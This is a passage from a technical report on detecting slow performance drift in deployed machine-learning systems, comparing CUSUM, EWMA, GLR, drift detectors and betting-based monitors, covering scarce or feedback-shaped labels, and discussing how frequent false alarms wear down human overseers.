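These figures are approximate because they treat error counts as normally distributed with a constant sigma, and the CUSUM formula leaves out noise. Noise usually makes the alarm come earlier, because the reset at zero stops lucky and unlucky readings from cancelling out. The manual for *spc*, Sven Knoth's software package for control charts, reproduces simulated delays that can be compared with the formula. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5.62, the formula gives 5.7 checks for a ramp of 0.5 sigma per check, and the simulated average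 is 5.5. At 0.05 sigma the figures are 25 and 21.6, and at 0.01 sigma they are 84 and 62. Interpolating between the simulated values suggests that the classifier's average delay would be 16 or 17 weeks, not 18. The average for the three-sigma alert is about 23 weeks.

### The slowest decline caught by a deadline

A team can also choose a deadline and use the formula to calculate the slowest ramp that the chart would catch by then. The table gives the results for the same CUSUM.

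| Deadline | Slowest weekly loss caught, 400 cases | Total loss by the deadline | Slowest weekly loss caught, 1,600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 0.17 points | 2.2 points | 0.08 points |
| 26 weeks | 0.06 points | 1.6 points | 0.03 points |
| 52 weeks | 0.024 points | 1.2 points | 0.012 points |

If the team can't tolerate a loss of more than one point, none of these deadlines is good enough with 400 cases a week. The table overstates how long slow ramps take to catch, because it ignores noise. At 400 cases a week, the chart would catch the ramp in the last row after around 40 weeks on average, by which time accuracy would have fallen by about one point.

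### Simulated comparisons of charts

The simulated delays in the manual come from a 2009 comparison by Zou, Liu and Wang. All the charts below test for changes in one direction and have an ARL₀ of about 1,730 checks.

| Drift per check | Weekly loss in the running example | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 sigma | 0.0014 points | 231 | 275 | 317 | 253 |
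| 0.01 sigma | 0.014 points | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.05 sigma | 0.07 points | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.1 sigma | 0.14 points | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 sigma | 0.7 points | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

At drift rates close to the classifier's, these charts differ by less than two checks in detection time, so the team gains little by tuning their settings. The settings matter more for very slow ramps, where a small allowance or a long memory helps. At 0.001 sigma per check, an EWMA chart with λ = 0.035 takes 215 checks to detect the drift, about a third fewer than the CUSUM with k = 0.75.

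Judging each reading alone makes detection slower. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, studied ramps including one of 0.075 sigma per check, almost exactly the classifier's rate. According to the manual's figures, a two-sided Shewhart chart takes 23.7 checks to catch it and an EWMA chart with λ = 0.133 takes 15.5, both with an ARL₀ of 465. Adding a rule for four out of five readings on the same side, with wider limits to offset the extra false alarms, cuts the Shewhart delay to 18.8 checks.

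### Charts designed for a ramp

A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart can look for a ramp directly. For every possible starting point, it finds the slope that best fits the readings since then. If yᵢ is the number of sigmas by which the i-th of those readings is worse than the reference, the evidence for a ramp is

(Σ i yᵢ)² / (2 Σ i²)

The chart raises an alarm when the largest of these values crosses a limit. The team doesn't need to guess the size of the change beforehand, and when the alarm is raised, the team gets estimates of the slope and the starting point.

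In *A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean*, Xu, Wang and Reynolds (2013) compared the GLR chart for linear ramps with one designed to detect a single lasting step. When the change was a linear ramp, the ramp chart detected it sooner over a wide range of rates and estimated its starting point better. Zou, Liu and Wang also found that a GLR chart for ramps performed best overall when false alarms were extremely rare. At more practical false-alarm rates, a generalised EWMA chart also gave good protection against both slow and fast ramps.

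Testing for a ramp instead of a step can speed up detection only slightly. Without noise, the best-fitting step starts a third of the way through the ramp and captures 8/9 of the evidence. Because evidence grows with the cube of time, detection with a step test takes only about 4% longer, or less than a week for the classifier. The error in the starting point is larger. Eighteen weeks into the decline, a chart that tests for a step would date the change to about week six, and engineers might investigate the wrong update.

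Designing a chart for a particular pattern can even slow detection. *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) tested changes that level off, as a decline in a self-updating system might. The Cuscore chart weights each reading based on the expected pattern. In one test, the shift rose from 1 sigma to 1.25 sigma, exactly matching that pattern, and the Cuscore detected it in 7.6 checks and an ordinary CUSUM in 7.8. When the shift followed the same pattern at half the size, the Cuscore took 27.8 checks and the CUSUM 24.0. Both charts had an ARL₀ of about 870.

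A better test for trends also doesn't help much if the chart still uses the Shewhart method. *Run Length Comparisons of Shewhart X Charts* reports that charts based on the most powerful tests for particular shifts performed almost identically to plain Shewhart charts. For small shifts and trends, extra rules for runs of readings did better than either type of chart.

A ramp chart is therefore most useful to a team that expects a steady decline and needs to know when it began. For detection alone, a CUSUM or EWMA chart is nearly as fast.

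### Robots with slowly corrupted sensors

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) argues that a sharp threshold separates the drift an AI agent can detect from the drift it treats as normal variation. Hong trained four simulated robots to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each robot, Hong also trained a separate neural network, called a world model, to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and action. The squared difference between predicted and actual readings served as a warning signal.

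Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding an error to the robot's velocity readings. In the main test, this error grew by a fixed amount, ε, at every step. Hong tried 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

Three kinds of detector monitored the prediction error. The first compared the error's exponential moving average with its level before the drift and needed up to 20 high readings in a row to trigger. The second checked for unusual variance over 50 steps. The third compared individual errors with the highest ones before the drift, using a window of five steps.

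With all three, the share of episodes that triggered an alarm rose steeply from almost none to almost all as ε increased. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the threshold lay between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the first detector's settings. The size of the world model hardly affected the threshold.

This result doesn't establish a general limit on detection, because Hong watched the growing sensor error for only 700 steps. A drift of 0.0003 per step produces an error of 0.21 in that time, and a drift a tenth as fast would produce the same error in 7,000 steps. If detection depends on the size of the error, a longer episode would make slower drifts detectable.

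Even a simple Shewhart chart has a threshold of this kind if drift must be caught by a deadline. In the running example, the three-sigma alert has a 7% chance of going off within a year if accuracy doesn't change. That chance rises to about 25% for a loss of 0.02 points a week, 87% for 0.05 and almost 100% for 0.1. A slow decline would still trigger the alert if it continued for long enough.

Hong's detectors also discard or discount old readings, which a CUSUM does not do while its sum stays above zero. Hong did try a CUSUM, but it raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift, and Hong calls such methods "fundamentally unsuited" to this signal. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the usual assumptions, such as independent readings from a stable process, don't hold for the world model's errors. Han and Tsung describe a common remedy for one of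 these problems, correlated readings, which is to model the correlation and chart the residuals. Hong reports no results for this remedy or for a CUSUM with a recalibrated limit, so it remains unclear whether a chart with a longer memory would have caught slower drift.

### Periodic drift and early collapse

In another test, the sensor error rose and fell in a wave that repeated every 100 steps. Hong reports that no detector flagged it at any intensity, and concludes that no monitor based on prediction error can detect periodic drift. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle. But the signal is a squared error, so deviations in opposite directions don't automatically cancel.

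The waves were also much smaller than the ramps with the same ε. At ε = 0.01, the ramp reached an error of 7 by the end of the episode, while the wave never exceeded 0.01. The largest wave peaked at 0.5, which a ramp of only 0.0007 per step would reach by the end. Detectors watching one of the robots, Walker2d, also raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift, which is hard to reconcile with detection rates near zero for waves. A fair test would use waves as large as the ramps and a detector designed to find them. Such detectors have existed for decades. Runger and Testik (2003) studied GLR and Cuscore charts for sine waves.

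With a drift of 0.05 per step, the one-legged robot, Hopper, fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that detection needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper was already fragile, falling in about half of episodes with almost no drift, but the result shows that a monitor can be sensitive enough to detect a change and still be useless if the system fails first. Hong recommends that other agents or supervisory systems also monitor fragile agents.

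### Undetectable drift and late detection

A monitor that measures the right thing against a correct, fixed reference can eventually detect any ramp that continues indefinitely, however slow, because the accumulated shift will exceed any allowance. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the noise, the number of checks and how much harm the team can accept.

Drift is undetectable in principle if the readings look the same with and without it. For example, overall accuracy can stay the same when accuracy falls for a small group of customers and rises for most others. More measurements of overall accuracy will never reveal the small group's loss.

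An uncertain reference can also hide a small permanent loss. If the reference comes from only 25 weekly samples, the team may be unable to distinguish a later loss of 0.2 points from a reference that was 0.2 points too high, however long it monitors. Running the original version alongside the current one would let the team tell them apart.

Even a tiny permanent loss is detectable with a correct reference, but possibly far too late. Xie and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between false alarms and delay with a shift of 0.1 sigma, which in the running example is a single lasting loss of 0.14 points. A CUSUM tuned to this shift, with an ARL₀ of 931, would take about 234 checks to catch it by Siegmund's formula. That is four and a half years at one check a week. Checking every five hours would shorten the delay to seven weeks, but reviewers would have to grade about 1,900 cases a day.

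## What to measure when labels are scarce or shaped by the system

CUSUM and EWMA charts perform as calculated only if people grade decisions promptly, the system has no effect on the outcomes that measure its accuracy, and the readings are independent and follow a known distribution. Self-updating systems often break these assumptions. A team can usually find something else to measure, but the alternatives differ a lot in what they can detect.

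### Monitoring inputs and confidence

If correct labels are slow or expensive to get, a team can monitor the model's inputs or its confidence instead. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews both methods for hospitals. An input monitor compares recent data, such as patients' ages, with data from an earlier period. A confidence monitor does the same with the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Both are practical to run on every decision.

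Neither monitor can detect a change in the right answer if the inputs stay the same. Suppose the company in the running example moves refund requests, which make up 5% of its messages, from the billing team to a new returns team. Customers write the same messages as before, and the classifier keeps sending refund requests to billing with the same confidence. Its accuracy falls from 92% to about 87%, but both monitors stay flat.

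Benchmarks confirm that detectors that use only inputs are poor at detecting changes in the rule linking inputs to labels. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran detectors on artificial data streams with one change halfway through. A detector that compared only inputs found shifts in the inputs within about 1,000 cases but missed every change in the rule. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on real datasets to which they had added changes. A detector that used only input features came first when they abruptly shuffled the input columns, but about 13th when they relabelled one of the classes.

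Acting on alarms about harmless shifts in the inputs can also waste labels. When Oda retrained a model after every alarm, retraining for a shift in the inputs alone used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

A model's confidence can be wrong even when it still ranks cases well. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven kidney injury prediction models for nine years. The models remained about as good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but their stated probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury, a change detectable only from the patients' outcomes.

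### Stable answers from a failing language model

A team can also automatically score the quality of a language model's text. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such scores warn of falling accuracy. In 100-turn conversations, models had to track quantities such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and every turn had an exact answer. The models' earlier replies stayed in the conversation, so a mistake could affect every later reply.

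Şenol measured stability by how similar repeated replies to the same prompt were, consistency by how often their final answers agreed, and coherence by how rarely consecutive reasoning steps contradicted each other. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |

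The model's stability rose as its answers went from mostly right to almost always wrong. Coherence fell slightly, but in a separate analysis of shorter maths conversations, both coherence and stability rose as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell. A model that has adopted a wrong figure can keep reasoning from it coherently. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a verified summary of the current figures, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65% instead of 9%.

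The models were fairly weak by current standards, and the tasks were too easy for the test to work on a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. The size of the collapse is therefore weak evidence about the best models, but the scores would miss the same problem in any model that reasons consistently from a false premise.

Even correct labels would not have helped much within a single conversation. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a test on n answers can reliably detect:

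drop ≥ (1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest drop detectable in a window of 20 turns is about 24 points. Pooling the same turns from 18 conversations lowers this to 5 points. These figures are for one check, and a drop must be larger to be detected with repeated checks.

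### Grading a small random sample

Grading a random sample of decisions is the most direct replacement for full labels, because it measures accuracy itself, whatever caused accuracy to change. The sample has to be random because reviewers who grade only complaints or low-confidence answers will miss errors that the model makes confidently and that customers don't report.

Automatic scores can make such a sample go further. Suppose a language model also grades all 10,000 of the classifier's weekly decisions, and reviewers still grade 400. If each grader records 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, a better estimate of the error rate is

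automatic error rate on all messages + average of (reviewer's grade − automatic grade) on the sample

The second term corrects the automatic grader's bias. If the grader and the reviewers disagree on 4% of messages, equally often in each direction, the standard error is about 1.04 percentage points instead of 1.36. Reviewers alone would have to grade nearly 700 messages to match that. If the automatic grader becomes too lenient, the estimate gets noisier but stays unbiased, because reviewers grade new messages every week. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses this kind of estimate to build a monitor with a controlled false alarm rate.

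Late labels are harder to replace. Oda's own monitor, which tracks changes in inputs and in labels separately, normally detected a change in the labels after 1,300 cases. It took 2,300 cases when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. A lender that waits a year to learn who defaults will therefore detect a bad update at least a year late, unless it uses an earlier sign such as a missed payment.

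### What a frozen test set catches

A frozen test set gives results immediately, because people labelled its cases before updating began. It also compares versions more precisely than fresh cases do. If exactly one of two versions is right on 1% of 10,000 frozen cases, and they otherwise agree, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.1 percentage points. Grading 10,000 fresh cases for each version would give a standard error of 0.38 percentage points.

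Such a set can catch what Guan and colleagues call "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on new data loses earlier knowledge, such as how to recognize a rare disease subtype. It can't catch outdated knowledge, because its labels are equally old. After the company reroutes refund requests, the old classifier still scores 92% on the frozen set, although its live accuracy has fallen to about 87%. If an update then teaches the classifier the new rule, live accuracy recovers but the frozen score falls to about 87%, which would trigger an alert on that score even though the classifier has improved.

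A team can help distinguish a change in the world from a bad update by grading a random sample of live cases as well as the frozen test set. If the score on the frozen test set holds steady while live accuracy falls, the world has probably changed. If both fall after an update, the update is more likely the cause.

### When treatment prevents the predicted harm

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the system has altered them. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat patients sooner after a warning, so some correctly flagged patients never develop septic shock, and their warnings look like mistakes. This effect of predictions on outcomes is a form of performativity.

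If a hospital monitors only patients who got no extra treatment, because the model predicts what would happen under standard care, the unadjusted harm rate will depend on whom doctors choose to treat. Suppose half of all patients have a 10% risk of harm and half have a 50% risk. If doctors give nobody extra treatment, 30% of patients come to harm. If they later treat four-fifths of the high-risk group, the rate among untreated patients falls to 17%, even though neither the model nor the patients' underlying risks have changed.

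Feng and colleagues compare outcomes at each level of predicted risk. They prove that results from untreated patients are still valid under either of two conditions, as long as each new outcome is unrelated to earlier monitored data once the prediction is known.

- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. Untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% then represent all patients with that prediction. If doctors also use other recorded facts, the comparison has to take those into account.
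- **Time-constant selection bias:** doctors may use information that nobody records, but the resulting bias at each level of predicted risk stays the same over time.

Suppose the true rate of harm among patients with a certain prediction is 30%, but the rate among untreated patients is only 24% because doctors treat those who look worst. If the bias stays at six points and the untreated rate rises to 34%, the true rate has risen to 40%, so the monitor underestimates the rate but correctly measures the ten-point increase. If doctors get better at spotting risky patients just as the model gets worse, the bias grows and hides part of the decline. In a simulation of this worst case, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

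### A CUSUM with changing limits

The monitor that Feng and colleagues built is a variant of the CUSUM. In its simplest form, each untreated patient contributes a score of yᵢ − pᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the predicted risk. For every possible starting point s, the chart adds up the scores since then and keeps the largest total:

C(t) = max over s of |Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)|, summed from patient s to patient t

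This "score-based" sum comes from the slope of the log-likelihood, which measures how much better the data would fit if the risks had shifted slightly. The full version adds a second score to detect risks that rise too steeply or too slowly with the prediction.

Feng and colleagues recalculate the chart's limit after every patient rather than keeping it fixed, because a patient with a 50% risk adds more noise than one with a 5% risk, and the mix of untreated patients keeps changing. They simulate many sets of outcomes for the same patients, assuming nothing has changed, and set the limit so that only a planned share of the simulated charts has crossed it so far. If the plan allows a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, spread evenly, 5% of the simulated charts will have crossed by the halfway point. In their tests, false alarms exceeded the target when the initial baseline came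 from too few patients.

The hospital also has to keep the data for updating the model separate from the data for monitoring it. If one patient's outcome is used for both, it affects later predictions as well as the monitor's record, so the outcomes are no longer independent in the way the method requires. Randomly assigning each patient to one purpose or the other avoids this, but leaves fewer patients for each.

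Retraining can also delay an alarm. In simulations, it delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a smaller change, fewer than half the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had corrected the model first. That is good if the updates repair the model, but a partial repair could leave a small error that takes much longer to detect.

### Nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues tested the method on records from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. A model predicted who would have nausea or vomiting after an operation, and patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs.

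One version was trained on records from January 2018 to May 2019, locked, and monitored from mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May. Possible causes include new medication practices, a different mix of patients during the pandemic and the effects of COVID-19 itself.

A second version of the model was retrained after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for updating and 60% for monitoring. Its chart detected no change in how well predicted risks matched outcomes. Retraining also raised its AUC from 0.59 to 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a patient who got sick than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, so even the improved model was weak.

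The results don't show that retraining prevented the decline. Splitting the data left fewer patients for the baseline, so monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, months after the suspected change. The two charts therefore cover different periods and start from different baselines.

### Making a small share of decisions at random

If a system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, the cleanest remedy is to make a few of those decisions at random. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a month and would normally reject 3,000. It approves a random 5% of those 3,000, or 150 people, and 45 of them default. Each of the 150 represents 20 applicants in that group, so about 900 of the 3,000 would have defaulted if approved. If 560 of the 7,000 ordinary borrowers default, the estimated default rate for all applicants is 14.6%, compared with 8% for the ordinary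 borrowers alone.

The lender knows the probability of each random approval, so it doesn't have to guess why some people got loans. However, these approvals lead to extra defaults. In medicine, randomising treatment may be unethical, though a hospital can sometimes randomise whether doctors see the model's recommendation.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated randomisation for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could book an early follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. A monitor that ignored the effect of these choices was the fastest to detect some changes and one of the slowest to detect others.

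Randomising with known probabilities removed the bias but did not always speed up detection. It helped when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, because ordinary practice produced few of them. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments, because it reduced their number. Among the methods that adjusted for doctors' choices, checking whether predictions were overconfident in any subgroup detected changes more reliably than checking average performance.

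### Drift detectors from machine learning

When a team doesn't know the normal error rate in advance, it can use a drift detector that estimates it from the data stream. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate pₜ over all t cases so far and its standard error sₜ = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)/t). It raises an alarm when

pₜ + sₜ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

where p_min and s_min are the values from the time when pₜ + sₜ was lowest. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that DDM can struggle with very slow drift. One reason is that old cases keep diluting new errors. In the running example, after 50 good weeks and ignoring noise, DDM would take about 24 weeks to catch the decline, compared with 18 for the CUSUM.

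*Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) describes the Page–Hinkley test as adding up how far each reading exceeds the average so far, minus an allowance. The test is essentially a CUSUM with a moving reference. After a long healthy period, the average moves little, so the test works much like an ordinary CUSUM. But if monitoring starts when the decline does, the average moves with the decline and hides half of it.

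ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent readings and tries many ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing, so smaller differences become detectable. That makes ADWIN better suited to slow drift than a fixed window, but it still needs a clear gap between the two averages. With a common default setting and 50 good weeks in the window, it would take roughly 27 weeks to detect the classifier's decline.

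### Betting that something has changed

Drift detectors usually come with rules of thumb or with guarantees that cover only a single test. *When Your Model Stops Working* points out that an ordinary test, repeated on an unlimited stream of data, will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Betting methods give a guarantee that remains valid at every point in the stream.

In the running example, the team starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the error rate is above 8%. After each graded message, it multiplies the capital by

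1 + 0.25 × (x − 0.08)

where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. An error multiplies the capital by 1.23 and a correct decision by 0.98. If the error rate is 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.23 + 0.92 × 0.98 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the team loses money on average.

| Errors in a week's 400 messages | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 2.7 |
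| 48 | 16.9 |

A capital of 1 grows to about 285 after two weeks with 48 errors each. Statisticians call the capital in such a fair game a "test martingale". *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that the capital ever reaches c to 1/c. If the team sets the alarm at 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often the team checks. This holds even if the messages aren't independent, as long as the chance of an error on the next one, given everything so far, is at most 8%.

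The weakness of this method is that the capital shrinks while the system is healthy. After a year of weeks with 32 errors each, two weeks with 48 errors each would no longer be enough to raise the capital to 100, and the team would need 17 such weeks.

### Restarting the bets

One solution is to place a new stake of 1 every week and add up the capital from all the bets. The total then follows

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × the week's multiplier

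*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises this idea. An e-detector is a non-negative quantity whose expected value, whenever the team stops, is at most the expected number of checks so far. If the team raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches c, its value at the alarm is at least c, so the average run length (the expected number of checks up to the alarm) must also be at least c. The team doesn't need to know the distribution of the data to get this guarantee.

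This guarantee delays detection only slightly in the running example. With a limit of 931 and ignoring noise, the total would cross the limit in week 19 of the decline, one week later than the CUSUM with the same average run length. The bet size of 0.25 suits this decline, and detection would take longer with a poorly chosen size. Shin and colleagues average several bets of different sizes to avoid relying on one guess. They applied their method to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's scores and detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. They assumed only that winning and losing margins had a maximum size.

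The bet against 8% still requires a known normal error rate. Vovk and colleagues avoid this by ranking each new case among all earlier ones. In their test, a model trained on white wines rated red ones, and the capital rose to about 10⁷⁰. But in some variants the capital stopped growing as red wines became "a new normal". A slow decline could go undetected in the same way, as with any moving reference.

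Podkopaev and Ramdas keep the reference fixed but allow for uncertainty about it. From labelled cases set aside at the start, they calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. They then update a lower bound on the error rate since release, and raise an alarm when

lower bound since release > upper bound at the start + tolerance

Both bounds can be calculated with betting-based methods, and the lower one holds at every moment. The team sets the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm. The method works with late or partial labels, but uncertainty about the reference adds a margin to the tolerance. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 starting cases, this margin was about 2.5 percentage points on top of a tolerance of 5.

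*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a related method that uses bets to monitor several possible decision thresholds at once and flags those whose error rates have become too high. It is uncertain how much delay such guarantees add in practice. Oda reports a 20% delay compared with repeated ordinary tests, but another comparison in the same paper gives delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long for clear changes.

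### Tests on gradual drift

Recent benchmarks show that gradual drift is harder to detect than sudden drift, but they differ on which detector to use. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but were slower. In Oda's tests with default settings, however, DDM had a false-alarm rate of 65%, compared with 18% for ADWIN and 13% for Page–Hinkley.

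The disagreement comes partly from the model that produces the errors. On one dataset with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with one simple classifier and 1,400 with another. DDM missed 40% to 80% of the changes, depending on the classifier, while ADWIN missed 20% to 40%. A team therefore has to measure a detector's false-alarm rate on its own system, during a period when nothing has changed, rather than take it from a published ranking.

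The type of signal also matters. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tested drift detectors on forecasts of computing demand. ADWIN and DDM raised no alarms under any kind of drift, and Page–Hinkley raised only one. DDM's formula is designed for answers that are either right or wrong, but these forecasts had errors of varying size. Updating the model on a fixed schedule worked better than waiting for any of these detectors to raise an alarm.

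Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on other datasets before testing it. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with older ones, had the best overall results, while Page–Hinkley and an EWMA detector were among the worst. The classifiers in this benchmark kept learning from correct labels, so their errors could rise and then fall again as they adapted. This favours detectors that react to brief increases, so the poor EWMA result here is consistent with the good results for EWMA charts with a fixed reference.

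Cerqueira and colleagues also used "gradual" to mean a mix of old and new conditions, and they left out continuous change in one direction. Their rankings therefore don't show which detector would best catch a classifier that loses 0.1 points a week.

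## Many monitors and few overseers

A loss of performance that affects one group of customers may show up only if the team charts that group separately. A team that tracks 10 measures for each of 20 groups has 200 charts, and each chart adds false alarms that someone has to answer.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the team checks each of the 200 measures once a day, and each chart averages 370 days between false alarms. Together the charts average 200/370, or about 0.54, false alarms a day, which is roughly one every two days. The average is the same even if the measures are related, although their false alarms then tend to come in bunches.

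Each chart needs an ARL₀ of 200 × 90 = 18,000 days, or 49 years, for the whole set to give only one false alarm every 90 days. The table shows how this affects the delay in detecting a lasting one-sigma shift. Both charts are two-sided, and the CUSUM figures use Siegmund's approximation with k = 0.5.

| Chart | Limit for an ARL₀ of 370 | Delay | Limit for an ARL₀ of 18,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
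| CUSUM | 4.8 | 10 days | 8.6 | 18 days |
| Shewhart | 3 sigma | 44 days | 4.03 sigma | 818 days |

The CUSUM takes only eight more days to detect the degradation, because its delay grows with the logarithm of ARL₀, the average run length before a false alarm. The Shewhart chart takes more than two years instead of six weeks.

Raising the CUSUM's limit adds more delay when the shift is smaller. For a shift of half a sigma, raising the limit from 4.8 to 8.6 increases the delay from 35 checks to 96. If the team designs the chart for that shift, with k = 0.25, the delay rises from 29 checks to 59. For the slow decline in the running example, raising the limit from 4.8 to 8.6 increases the noise-free delay from about 18 weeks to 22. At 10,000 messages a week, those four extra weeks mean about 800 more errors.

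### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the measures decline. Suppose four of the 200 measures start a real decline each year, and the charts eventually catch all four. Charts with an ARL₀ of 370 raise about 200 × 365/370 = 197 false alarms a year, so only 4 of 201 alarms, or 2%, are real. If each investigation takes half a day, the overseer spends about 100 working days a year on alarms, about 98 of them on false ones. Raising the ARL₀ to 18,000 cuts false alarms to about four a year, so about half of all alarms are real.

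With four declines a year among 200 measures, any one measure starts to decline about once in 18,250 daily checks. Most alarms will be real only if each chart gives false alarms less often than that. Adding measures just in case therefore makes the average alarm less likely to be real, unless the new measures decline as often as the old ones.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Much of the evidence on how people respond to false alarms comes from hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward were actionable. They timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially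 critical alarms. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

| Nonactionable alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, so alarm fatigue may not be the whole explanation. An overseer who gets an alarm every two days is also under much less pressure than a nurse who gets 80 in two hours. But the share of alarms worth acting on, 2% in the example above, is close to the ward's.

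Repeated alerts may be particularly harmful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million software reminders to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits they handled made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to a different kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

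Merging repeated alarms, an obvious response to this finding, can hide a steady decline, which also produces repeated alarms. If software mutes a chart after someone dismisses its first alarm, the decline can continue unnoticed.

False alarms can also reduce the benefit of an accurate detector. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* followed about 3,000 patients whose doctors looked for bowel growths, some with help from one of two AI systems. Both systems flagged every growth, but only the one with fewer false positives (0.6%) significantly increased the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth. The systems may have differed in other ways too.

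Studies disagree about whether false alarms change behaviour. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled or avoided alarms. In a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people ignored warnings whether the warnings were mostly right or often wrong. Earlier driving studies disagreed about whether more false alarms make people less likely to respond.

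Better guidance on handling alarms may help only partly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms nurses in intensive care units dealt with effectively rose only from 38.9% to 46.9% after they were given such a manual.

There are more opinions than measurements about AI monitoring. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops described high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and difficulty keeping human checks in step with rapid rollouts. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly. The report mentions alert fatigue only in connection with user surveys, which one participant expected people to ignore or to answer only when unhappy.

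### Pooling measures into one chart

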